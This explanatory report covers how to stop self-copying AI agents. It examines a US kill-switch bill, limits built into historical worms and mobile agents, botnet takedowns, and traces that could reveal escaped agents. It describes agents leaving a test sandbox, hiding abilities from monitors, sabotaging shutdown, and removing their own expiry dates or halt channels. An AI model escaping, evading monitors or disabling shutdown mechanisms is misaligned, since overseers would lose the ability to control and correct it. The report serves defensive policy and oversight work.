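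The bill applies to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also run the system, offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after any of these incidents:

- The system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour that nobody intended.
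- Someone or something sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction.
- The system hides its abilities or actions from a monitor.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence, which is a better test than the company's word. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

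Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order. The smallest company covered would earn $20 million from its system in about 15 days. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system would earn nearly seven times the $20 million fine every day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than shutting the system down.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in in July, even though *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of its sponsor, Ted Lieu, presents it as an answer to that incident. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had left the sandbox. Congress could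 remove the doubt by stating that the exemption ends when a system leaves its test environment.

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that doesn't happen, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Lieu will by then be chair of the House Democratic caucus, which should help its chances.

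A similar Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down. In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the request failed. A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access.

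Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to the focus on kill switches. He argues that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The July incident partly supports him, since OpenAI took much longer to notice its agents than to begin stopping them. But it then needed ten days to reach the last known piece, so the ability to stop agents also needs work.

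Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

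Britain has no dedicated AI law. A private member's bill that Lord Holmes introduced in 2025 would have created an AI authority but given it no power to order shutdowns.

The US bill would bind companies that run large models and sell access to them, most of which are the models' developers. It would not let them switch off copies they do not host, such as downloaded models running on other people's computers.

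## Limits built into programs that copy themselves

A stop command has to reach every copy of an agent, which is hard to ensure if the copies can make more copies. Programmers faced this problem with worms long before AI agents existed. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (Szor, 2005) gives one definition of a worm as a self-contained program that spreads whole, without attaching itself to another file. Some worms had built-in limits, and so did the "mobile agents" of the 1990s.

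### The Xerox worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that borrowed idle computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. More than 100 computers shared a network there, and at night many did nothing but test their own memory. Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and every segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy.

1. A segment queried one machine after another until one replied that it was idle.
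2. It asked that machine to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load.
3. The segments sent one another regular status reports.
4. If one segment's reports stopped, the others presumed it dead and gave one of their number the job of finding a replacement.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. When someone restarted a machine, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so it could no longer start properly and the worm kept looking for more machines. They could not tell which machines still had live segments of the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms.

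They had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special packet across the network telling every segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. All of them stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

The packet worked because one network connected all the segments and the corruption hadn't damaged the code that read the packet. An operator whose agents have spread across several companies' machines can't rely on either condition.

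Shoch and Hupp also found that a broken connection could make a worm grow. If a fault separated a worm's two segments, each started a replacement for the other, so there were four segments when the connection returned. An operator who restarts an agent that is still running but cut off likewise creates a duplicate.

The researchers reprogrammed each segment to treat repeated missed reports as its own failure and shut itself down. They also added a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the initial tests, worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, and one ran for more than a month.

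### Telescript permits

In the 1990s, a mobile agent was a program that could move to another computer while running, for example to look for theatre tickets. It had no AI model. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes Telescript, the first commercial system for mobile agents. Its agents could run only inside an "engine", an interpreter installed on each participating machine.

Every agent had a permit that could limit its lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computing it did. The system destroyed any agent that exceeded a limit. An agent could read its permit but not extend it. An agent permitted to create others could give them only rights it already had, and it had to share its computing allowance with them.

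The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that place's group of machines could each set a permit, and the strictest limit applied. If they allowed ten, two and five minutes, the agent got two minutes. In White's example, a shopping agent uses at most 90% of its time and computing allowance and keeps the rest for the journey home. An AI agent could similarly reserve part of its allowance for saving its work.

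### Finding and ending orphans

A permit limited what a lost agent could do, but it did not help the owner find it. Baumann (1997) considered this problem at the University of Stuttgart in *A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems*. Baumann counts any agent that its owner no longer needs as an "orphan", even if the program that started it is still running.

One method gives each agent a supply of "energy". Using computing time, memory or services reduces the supply, and the machine removes any agent that runs out. An agent can ask its owner for more. A copy's energy comes out of its parent's supply, so copying doesn't increase the total. If an agent with 100 units makes four copies and divides its energy equally, each of the five agents has 20 units.

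The energy method works less well if the owner is often offline. An owner who connects only every other week would have to give each agent a lot of energy, which largely defeats the purpose of the limit. The owner also can't know when an agent will run out, because a sleeping agent uses little energy.

In another method, each machine keeps a pointer to the agent's next destination. The owner can follow this trail to the agent and stop it, but one unreachable machine breaks the trail. If each machine is reachable 99% of the time, independently of the others, a trail through 50 machines is complete only about 60% of the time.

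Baumann and Rothermel (1998), in *The Shadow Approach*, combine a trail with a time limit. The owner creates a placeholder, called a shadow, on a machine that is always online:

1. The system assigns each agent to the shadow and gives it a time to live, for example an hour.
2. When the hour is up, the agent's current machine contacts the shadow. The agent cannot move during this check.
3. If the shadow still exists, it records where the agent is and can grant another hour.
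4. If the owner has removed the shadow, the machine deletes the agent.

A new agent gets its parent's shadow and only its parent's remaining time, so the time limit works as a lease on the whole family of agents. After the owner removes the shadow, every agent should therefore be gone within the time to live plus the time allowed for contacting the shadow. If the time to live is an hour and the time allowed for contact is five minutes, the limit is 65 minutes. An owner who can't wait that long can also follow the trail from an agent's last recorded location.

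| Method | What it stores and where | How the owner finds an agent | What one lost machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescript permit | Limits, attached to the agent | The permit gives no location | Interrupts the agents there; the others keep their limits |
| Energy | Remaining supply, attached to the agent | Only when it asks for more | If it is the owner's machine, agents run out of energy |
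| Trail | A pointer on each machine the agent has left | By following the pointers | Breaks the trail if it is on the route |
| Shadow | A placeholder on one machine and recent pointers on others | From the last recorded location | On the trail, hides an agent until its next check; at the shadow, ends all its agents after repeated attempts at contact |

Baumann and Rothermel acknowledge that their method handles long failures poorly. If the shadow's machine is down for a day, healthy agents stop running. The Stuttgart group built all three methods into Mole, its own research system, but neither paper reports a test against an agent that tried to evade them.

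All these methods also work only if every machine enforces the rules. A Telescript agent could not run without an engine, but an AI agent's program can run on almost any computer. Today's closest equivalent to the engine is the model provider, which could count each call against an allowance that an agent shares with its copies. An agent with its own copy of the model's weights would avoid this limit.

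### Bontchev's conditions for a beneficial virus

Some programmers have proposed using worms and viruses for useful jobs. In 1994 Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, collected objections from an online forum about viruses and sorted them into twelve:

- **Technical:** nobody controls where a virus goes; antivirus software can't easily tell a good one from a bad one; copies waste resources; the author can't recall a faulty version; it may break other programs; and an ordinary program could do the same job.
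- **Ethical and legal:** it changes people's data without permission, may cost them technical support, gives attackers something to adapt, and gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse.
- **Psychological:** users lose trust in their machines, and the word "virus" has a bad name.

Asking users for permission each time does not fully solve the control problem. Bontchev gives the example of a hospital computer that has to run an urgent program while a virus waits for someone to answer its question.

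Bontchev thought a self-copying program could meet the objections under certain conditions. It should be self-contained, use few resources and leave other programs alone. By default it should not spread, and it should enter a machine only after the owner has sent a signed invitation. The program and the machine should verify each other's identity, and the owner should be able to end the program with a signed "terminate yourself" message.

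The signatures correct a weakness in an earlier proposal by Fred Cohen, a computer scientist who favoured beneficial viruses. Cohen's "maintenance virus" looked for an invitation file on each machine but checked only the file's name, so anyone who could create a file with that name could invite the virus.

Bontchev's most successful example is an antivirus package that updates each computer as it logs in to a company's network. Computers whose users refuse the update cannot connect. Bontchev accepts that most people would not call this a virus. It is much closer to ordinary software distribution, which suggests that the conditions remove most of what made viruses distinctive.

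Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008) reports a proposal to spread software patches by worm-like methods. Schneier argues in *Benevolent Worms* that good software distribution lets people choose what to install, stop an installation and see what is installed where, while a worm runs without consent and keeps spreading until something halts it. In a 2005 post with the same title, he adds that nobody can shut down a self-propagating system after finding a fault. The Xerox worm could be shut down, but it had a stop message and ran on a single network.

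The objection that an ordinary program could do the same job as one that copies itself applies well to AI agents. An agent that needs help can ask a launcher, a program outside its control, to start another instance instead of copying itself. The launcher can count the instances, record which agent requested each one and refuse further requests.

### Nematodes

In *Nematodes*, Aitel (2005) proposed worms called nematodes that would spread through a company's network to help protect it. Before spreading to a machine, a nematode would look up that machine's address on a "nematoken" server and go ahead only if the server confirmed that it was allowed. It would treat no reply as a refusal, so the worms would stop spreading if the server were lost.

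A nematode could also carry a map of permitted moves. For example, the map might allow it to enter one network only from another named network. Aitel noted that private addresses make such checks hard. Many companies use the same private addresses internally, so an address alone doesn't show whose network it belongs to.

In *Nematodes*, Naraine (2005) reports that Aitel demonstrated the system at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. In his slides, Aitel says version 0.1 of the worm does nothing useful beyond replicating, and he lists the means of control as future work.

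Under Bontchev's scheme, the receiving machine can refuse a program it did not invite. Aitel's nematode would check for permission itself, so a version without the check could spread to any vulnerable machine. A permission server limits copying well only if the receiving machines enforce its answers.

### Expiry dates in malicious worms

The authors of some malicious worms gave them expiry dates.

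| Worm | When it appeared | Expiry date | What the date did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobig.F | August 2003 | 10 September 2003 | Stopped it emailing copies of itself, but not trying to download new code |
| Welchia | August 2003 | 1 January 2004 | Made it delete itself when the machine's clock showed 2004 |
| Stuxnet | Discovered in June 2010 | 24 June 2012 | Stopped it spreading |

Copies of Sobig could still fetch instructions after the worm's expiry date, so infected machines remained unsafe. Similarly, an operator who stops an agent from copying itself still has to deal with the copies that already exist.

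Welchia's author apparently meant it to help. It removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the Microsoft patch that would keep Blaster out. But its search for vulnerable machines flooded networks with traffic. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September 2003 it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Its expiry date was more than four months after its release, too late to prevent any of this.

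Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, also had a copying limit, under which an infected USB drive normally passed it to no more than three computers. It still reached about 100,000 machines, partly because it could spread over local networks. Even without other routes, a limit of three per copy allows rapid growth. If every copy makes three more, the tenth round alone produces 59,049 copies.

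### How fast copies grow back

Suppose there are $N$ copies, their number doubles every $D$ days, and a stop command ends a share $q$ of them. The remaining $(1-q)N$ copies return to the original number after $t$ days, where

$$(1-q)N \times 2^{t/D} = N, \qquad t = D\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

If $D$ is one day and $q$ is 99%, a stop reduces 10,000 copies to 100, and the population recovers in 6.6 days. Raising $q$ to 99.9% delays recovery by only another 3.3 days. Reaching every copy is much harder. Even if the command has a one in 10,000 chance of missing any given copy, the chance that it reaches all 10,000 is about 37%.

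Repeating the stop command helps if it misses different copies each time. The population shrinks over time only if the operator repeats the command before the population has recovered, so the formula also gives the longest useful gap between commands. If a daily command stops 99% of copies and the survivors double before the next one, 10,000 copies fall to 100, grow to 200, then fall to two. But if the same copies survive every time because they ignore the command, repeating it achieves nothing.

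The effect of an expiring permission or a quota depends on how the operator sets it up. The table covers a hypothetical case in which each copy makes one new copy a day and a stop has just cut the number of copies from 10,000 to 100.

| Limit | What happens to the 100 survivors |
|---|---|
| None | Back to 10,000 in 6.6 days |
| Each copy expires three days after its own creation | Back to 10,000 in about 7.6 days |
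| All copies expire on the same date, three days away | Grow to at most 800, then all expire |
| Central quota of 10,000 copies, left open after the stop | Back to 10,000 in 6.6 days, but no further |
| Central quota closed to new copies before the stop | Stay at 100 |
| Quota closed and a shared expiry date three days away | Stay at 100, then all expire |

Giving each copy its own three-day limit barely helps because each can make three more copies before it expires, and the population still grows by about 84% a day. The segments of one of the Xerox test worms similarly shut down after a random time, but the worm replaced them and survived. A shared expiry date works much better because a new copy cannot outlast its parent, as with Baumann and Rothermel's shadow.

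A quota limits how many copies can run at once, but their number can grow back if new copies are allowed to replace stopped ones. The operator should therefore block new copies before sending the stop command. Any copies still running after the command can act until their permission expires or someone finds them.

Daily doubling is only an example, and AI agents would need money or computing power to sustain it. If a highly active agent costs an estimated $75 a day, 10,000 would cost $750,000 a day. An operator's spending cap could stop this growth early, but it would not affect agents running on stolen machines.

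### Copies that lose their limits

The calculations for expiry dates and quotas assume that every copy keeps its limits, but a copying error can remove a limit that is part of the program. Growing from one copy to 10,000 takes 9,999 copying operations. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of losing the expiry date, the chance that at least one copy loses it is about 63%.

A single copy without an expiry date could undo the whole design. If its line doubled every day, it would have 10,000 descendants in 13.3 days, none with an expiry date. The other copies would expire on time, so eventually only the copies that never expire would remain.

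Ordinary software can usually avoid accidental copying errors by checking a signature or hash whenever it makes a copy. That doesn't help with an AI agent that can edit its own code, because the agent may remove the check along with the limit. An agent might do this even if it has no desire to survive, for example because it treats an expiry date as a bug that stops it from finishing a long task.

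An agent's expiry date and the count of its copies should be kept in systems the agent cannot change, such as the service that issues its credentials or the model provider's account records. A copy that deletes its own record of the expiry date would still lose access to those services on time.

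## What botnet takedowns show about remote shutdown

Limits on copying have to be in place before the copies spread. Botnet takedowns are the closest thing to a record of how well remote shutdown works after a program has spread to hundreds of thousands of computers. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from a criminal, usually without their owners' knowledge. Police and security companies have often had to stop the programs that run botnets with no help from whoever wrote them.

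### How infected computers get their orders

Home and office networks usually block incoming connections, so botnet malware connects out to its operators for instructions. In the simplest design, every copy contacts a fixed command server. Coreflood, which stole banking details for nearly a decade, worked this way, so anyone who took over its servers could send instructions to every infected computer.

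Computed domain names are harder to take over. Every copy of the malware puts the date into the same formula and gets the same list of domain names, and the operators register one of them when they want to send orders. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the Conficker worm used this method from November 2008, producing 250 names a day. Defenders had to block every name because the operators needed only one.

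A version released in early 2009 produced 50,000 names a day, and each computer tried 500 of them. A single name therefore reached only about 1% of the computers each day, but the operators could register several. If defenders blocked 99.9% of the names, the 50 they missed would let the operators reach a share of

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.39$$

or about 39% of the computers in one day.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each device keeps a list of other devices and gets its orders and updates from them, so there is no central server to seize. Each device in the Mozi botnet, which infects routers and video recorders, lists 128 others, according to *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026). Defenders can try to fill these lists with false entries so that the devices lose touch with one another. Some botnets combine designs, as Gameover Zeus did by using computed domain names as a backup for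 its peer-to-peer network.

### Sinkholes and what they count

A sinkhole is a server that defenders put at an address infected computers contact. It can log each request, ignore it or send a reply. The malware's requests help defenders locate infected computers because each log entry includes the time and the computer's internet address. That address identifies the internet provider, which can usually work out which customer had it at that time.

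The number of addresses in the log can be higher or lower than the number of infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined more than five years of Conficker logs. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months. A hundred infected computers that were online every day for a week could appear as 700 addresses in Germany but only about 100 in the Netherlands. Conversely, an office with 2,000 infected computers behind one shared address looks like a single infection.

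The overcount grows with the length of the counting period. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, took over an IP address that the PlugX worm still contacted. Sekoia recorded up to 100,000 IP addresses connecting to it each day, but about 2.5 million over six months. Asghari and colleagues limited this error by counting addresses per hour. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, so it is better for tracking trends than for estimating totals.

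An identifier in each request would help tell devices apart, though it can mislead. A Mozi device gets a new identifier each time the malware reinfects it, so one device can look like several. In the Coreflood case, the FBI could not tell individual computers apart because it had chosen not to collect the content of their messages.

### Nine takedowns compared

The sizes below are estimates, and some of them count every infection over months or years.

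| Botnet and date of action | Size before | What defenders did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | More than 5 million computers | Registered its domain names in advance | Operators lost most of it; nearly 1 million computers still had it six years later |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands of computers | Sent stop commands, and removal commands to owners who agreed | Down 95% in about two months |
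| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Redirected computers to a substitute server | Operators lost control; infections down 31% in six weeks |
| Retadup, 2019 | More than 850,000 computers | Made copies delete themselves | Copies that connected to the new server disappeared |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million computers in under ten months | Sent an uninstaller with a timer | A new version appeared seven months after the uninstaller ran |
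| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000 computers | Sent an uninstaller | A new version appeared within four months |
| Mozi, 2023 | Up to 1.5 million devices over its lifetime | Someone sent a program that replaced it | About 12,500 devices a day in 2025 |
| PlugX, 2023–2025 | 45,000 US addresses | Sent a self-delete command | Gone from about 4,258 US computers and networks |
| DanaBot, 2025 | More than 300,000 computers | Seized servers and charged 16 people | A new version appeared six months later |

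### Conficker stayed cut off but not cleaned up

In early 2009, Microsoft, domain registries and researchers formed a group to register Conficker's domain names before its author could. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name for the next ten days.

Blocking the names needed constant attention. The group had to check each list for names that belonged to real businesses. One of the names for 13 March was a Southwest Airlines address, which millions of infected computers could have overwhelmed, so the airline redirected it. On 10 and 17 March the group missed two names, and more computers upgraded to the version with 50,000 names. That version could also get updates directly from other infected computers. In April Conficker's author used this route to install fake antivirus software,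 although the group was still blocking the names.

A takedown can also fail because the defenders run out of money. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the computed domain names of another botnet, Srizbi. It could afford to do so for only about two weeks, and then the operators regained control.

Conficker's author abandoned it, so Asghari and colleagues could measure how fast an infection disappears when nobody is maintaining it. In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number halves about every 18 months and takes nearly ten years to fall by 99%. Countries with national clean-up programmes did no better than others. Internet providers may have decided that contacting customers about a botnet without an operator was not worth the cost.

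This was probably a mistake, because computers that still carry malware from a defunct botnet are often vulnerable to active malware. About 15% of the addresses in the Gameover Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared one day at a time, which is still high for two infections that each affected a small share of internet users.

### Coreflood needed the same order again and again

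The Coreflood malware kept running if its command server did not respond, so switching the servers off would not have stopped it. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* reports that in April 2011 the authorities seized five servers and 29 domain names. A court also allowed them to set up substitute servers that sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop the malware.

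The command stopped Coreflood only until the infected computer restarted. Coreflood then ran again and contacted the substitute server, which had to resend the command. In the meantime the malware could not update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to release updates that could detect it.

Between 13 and 22 April, daily requests from US computers fell by nearly 90%, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Requests from abroad fell by more than 75%, although the FBI sent no stop commands there, so blocking the updates probably caused much of the decline. The figures may overstate the operation's effect, because 22 April was Good Friday and many office computers would have been off. The US government acknowledged that a computer sends more requests if it restarts several times a day and none if it stays off.

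Even a temporary stop was valuable. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped running, staff could investigate and make repairs without first having to prevent further data loss.

eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* reports that the botnet had shrunk by 95% by June. The FBI then proposed to switch off its own server, which was taking up a lot of staff time. It told the court that the remaining copies of the malware would start running again, but the criminals could not reach them without the seized domain names.

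### Permission to change other people's computers

Temporarily stopping a program on someone else's computer is easier to justify than deleting it. Owners could opt out of the Coreflood stop command, but the FBI asked for written consent before removing the malware. *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011) describes how the FBI first tested the removal command on computers it had infected itself. By June, only 24 victims had agreed, all of them large organisations. The FBI sent their computers about 19,000 removal commands, with no reported side effects (Krebs on Security, 2011). Finding the other owners was much harder because internet providers reassign addresses, so the FBI had to keep sending the providers new lists.

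French police removed Retadup, a worm that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, without waiting for each owner's consent. Avast, an antivirus company, had found a design flaw that let whoever controlled the command server make the worm delete itself. Avast contacted the police in late March 2019, and they received approval in July. SecurityWeek reports that most of the infected computers were in Latin America, so a French decision changed machines in Peru and Venezuela. The removal was less intrusive than sending an uninstaller because, Avast told Dark Reading, it did not run any extra code on the infected computers.

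After the servers of Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, were seized in January 2021, German police sent infected computers an uninstaller with a timer, which removed Emotet on 25 April. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the number of remaining infections at roughly one million. But TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a police figure of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers. The first figure probably includes many computers that were no longer in contact with the servers, so the uninstaller may have reached far fewer than a million.

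The uninstaller deleted the settings that started Emotet but left other files in place, along with any malware that Emotet had already brought in. It was unclear whether the uninstaller ran on computers in the United States.

PlugX shows that taking control of a botnet can be cheap even when getting permission to remove the malware is slow. Sekoia paid $7 to take over an address that the worm's operators had abandoned. It knew how to make the worm delete itself but left the decision to each country's authorities. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) recounts that the FBI obtained warrants and announced in January 2025 that it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The announcement came about 16 months after Sekoia took over the address. PlugX spread on USB drives, and a self-delete command cannot reach a drive that is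 unplugged.

### Whose orders the malware accepts

Police could stop Coreflood because it accepted commands from any server at the right address. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets already checked that commands came from their own operators.

Conficker's author used encryption to stop anyone else from commanding the worm. Researchers who registered the domain names it contacted could count the infected computers and keep the author out, but they could not order the worm to remove itself, which is one reason it lasted so long. CAIDA, an internet research group, overstates this access when it describes the worm as open to whoever registers its names.

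The FBI dealt with this problem in the Qakbot case by taking over part of the botnet's infrastructure. It installed replacement software with a new encryption key on the computers that relayed commands, so the operators could no longer send them. It then directed infected computers to an uninstaller.

A botnet that accepts orders from anyone also attracts other criminals. When the US Department of Justice asked a court in 2017 for permission to take over the Kelihos botnet, one of its reasons was to keep another criminal from taking control of it.

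### Gameover Zeus and Mozi

A peer-to-peer design makes a takedown harder but not impossible. Police and security companies began taking over the peer-to-peer botnet Gameover Zeus on 30 May 2014. In a speech three days later, the US Department of Justice said they had freed more than 300,000 computers over the weekend while the botnet's operators tried to regain control of them. The Department said more would be freed as their owners switched them on.

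By 11 July nearly all the active computers were contacting only the substitute server, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Infections had fallen by only 31%, so most of the malware was still on the computers but cut off from its operators.

In late 2023 someone, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the Mozi botnet an update that replaced its malware with a harmless program, and many people considered the botnet dead. Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had counted 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so either the update missed many devices or the botnet grew back.

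Nobody appears to be running Mozi, since Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions. But it still spreads, because every infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it on, and the update did not fix the flaws that let it in. The median infection lasted about ten hours, so new infections must constantly replace old ones. At one Pakistani provider, the number of infected sources rose from four to 1,014 after September 2025, perhaps because customers had connected old, vulnerable devices.

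Only 83 devices, or 0.02% of the total, stayed active throughout the measurements and appeared on the lists of 71% of the others. Removing them could break up the network, but Mohammed and colleagues did not test this.

### The domain that stopped WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the name and registered it for about $11 to track the infection. Most new copies stopped at once, which Hutchins had not expected.

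The worm's creators may have meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request. The domain had to stay reachable for the worm to stay dormant. Other attackers soon tried to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic from infected devices. If they had succeeded, copies that were still spreading would have started encrypting files again.

The check also failed on networks where computers could reach the internet only through a proxy, a machine that relays their requests, because the worm did not use one. It failed, too, where an administrator had blocked the domain as suspicious. The kill switch did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted.

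### Operators who stayed free

Several botnets returned because their operators, or the operators' business partners, were still active. Ukrainian police arrested two people suspected of running Emotet, according to PortSwigger's *Malware-as-a-Service trailblazer finally zapped out of existence*. But in November 2021 another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The FBI announced no arrests when it took down Qakbot in August 2023, and a new version was circulating by December. DanaBot returned in November 2025, six months after its servers went offline.

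The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* describes how US authorities charged Evgeniy Bogachev with running the Gameover Zeus botnet. They did not catch him, and within weeks security researchers reported that the gang was distributing new malware.

However, arrests do not determine whether a takedown works. Coreflood shrank by 95% before the authorities had identified its operators, and Mozi keeps running without any operators. An operator who stays free can rebuild a botnet, but having to rebuild means the takedown worked.

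### A shutdown channel for AI agents

Police had to find a flaw or seize a server before they could shut down each botnet. An agent's operator can prepare the shutdown channel before the agent starts by choosing the address the agent contacts, keeping the key that signs its orders, testing the halt and getting permission from cloud companies in their contracts. Approval alone took more than three months in the Retadup takedown. Advance permission covers only the companies that gave it, so an agent on hijacked computers would raise the same legal questions as a botnet.

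A bigger difference is that agents can change how they behave. The FBI could test Coreflood's removal command because copies of the same program respond in the same way. Conficker copies needed an update from their author to evade the working group, and the first such update appeared four days after the group went public. An agent might remove the channel on its own, just as it might remove its expiry date. The operator would then see the number of agents in contact fall to zero, as in a successful takedown.

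A recovery channel can also help an attacker. Botnet operators use one channel for halts, updates and new tasks, so whoever takes it over can issue all three. An agent's halt channel should accept only orders to stop, and all other commands should require a separate key. Someone who stole the halt key could then cause an outage but could not give the agents new tasks.

How software behaves when it loses contact with its control server matters just as much. Coreflood kept running when its server did not answer, and WannaCry started running when it got no response. An agent with a lease would stop if it could not renew the lease, so attackers who flooded the renewal server with traffic would stop healthy agents rather than keep harmful ones running.

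The operator also has to keep control of the channel's address for as long as any copy might still contact it. For Conficker, that would have been more than six years. If the operator let the address lapse, a stranger could take it over for a few dollars, as Sekoia did with PlugX. The stranger could not send orders without the key, but could see where every remaining agent was and block any halt command sent through it.

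## Finding agents that do not report

An agent that never had an identifier, beacon or lease, or has dropped them, still has to run somewhere, query a model and contact whatever it acts on. These activities leave traces on other people's machines. The traces are weaker evidence than a beacon because ordinary software leaves similar ones.

### Traces that outsiders could look for

A model provider keeps records of each call, and a cloud company knows which machines a customer rents and how hard they are working. Payments link an account to a card, a bank or a cryptocurrency wallet. Every website an agent contacts can log an IP address. Agents can also have habits that could help locate them, such as always choosing the same cloud company.

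In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues drew on published research and 14 expert interviews to list 12 traces. They rated how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report an AI misbehaving | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
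| Plausible explanations that hide what the AI is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Software vendors' security records | Medium | Medium |
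| Habits in how an agent sets up its machines and web addresses | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity without breaks or at inhuman speed | Medium | Low |

The ratings are based on judgement. Unexpected connections or copies come closest to showing an escape, but they are the hardest trace for outsiders to monitor. Transcripts are much easier to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had published between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of scheming. But this method can't find an agent that no user is watching.

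The interviewees doubted that some of the technical traces would work. One software engineer thought trying to tell agents from people this way was futile, because both use the same devices and browsers. A security engineer said that years of work on flagging unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded". OpenAI's alert of 19 July is a partial counterexample. Unusual use of identities triggered it, but the agents had already been on the internet for 11 days.

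Another possible sign is an unexplained repair to a security flaw. An agent that breaks into a machine would probably fix the flaw it used, to keep other intruders out. Bollinger and colleagues see no direct equivalent to this among human attackers. However, the Welchia worm tried to patch the machines it infected in 2003, so a repair alone would not prove that an agent had been there.

### The case for watching model providers

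Bollinger and colleagues emphasize monitoring traffic to model providers above other methods. A leading model needs at least eight to 16 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and some need 72 or more. Few companies offer this on a large scale, so an agent that depends on a leading model has to contact one of them at every step of its reasoning. Whoever runs the agent's network can see these connections, even though encryption hides their contents. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

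A connection to a model shows only that some program is using it, as a lot of ordinary software now does. According to the paper, an agent's traffic stands out only when its volume or timing is unusual. Context would also help, because calls to a model would be suspicious from a hospital's heating controller but not from a programmer's laptop.

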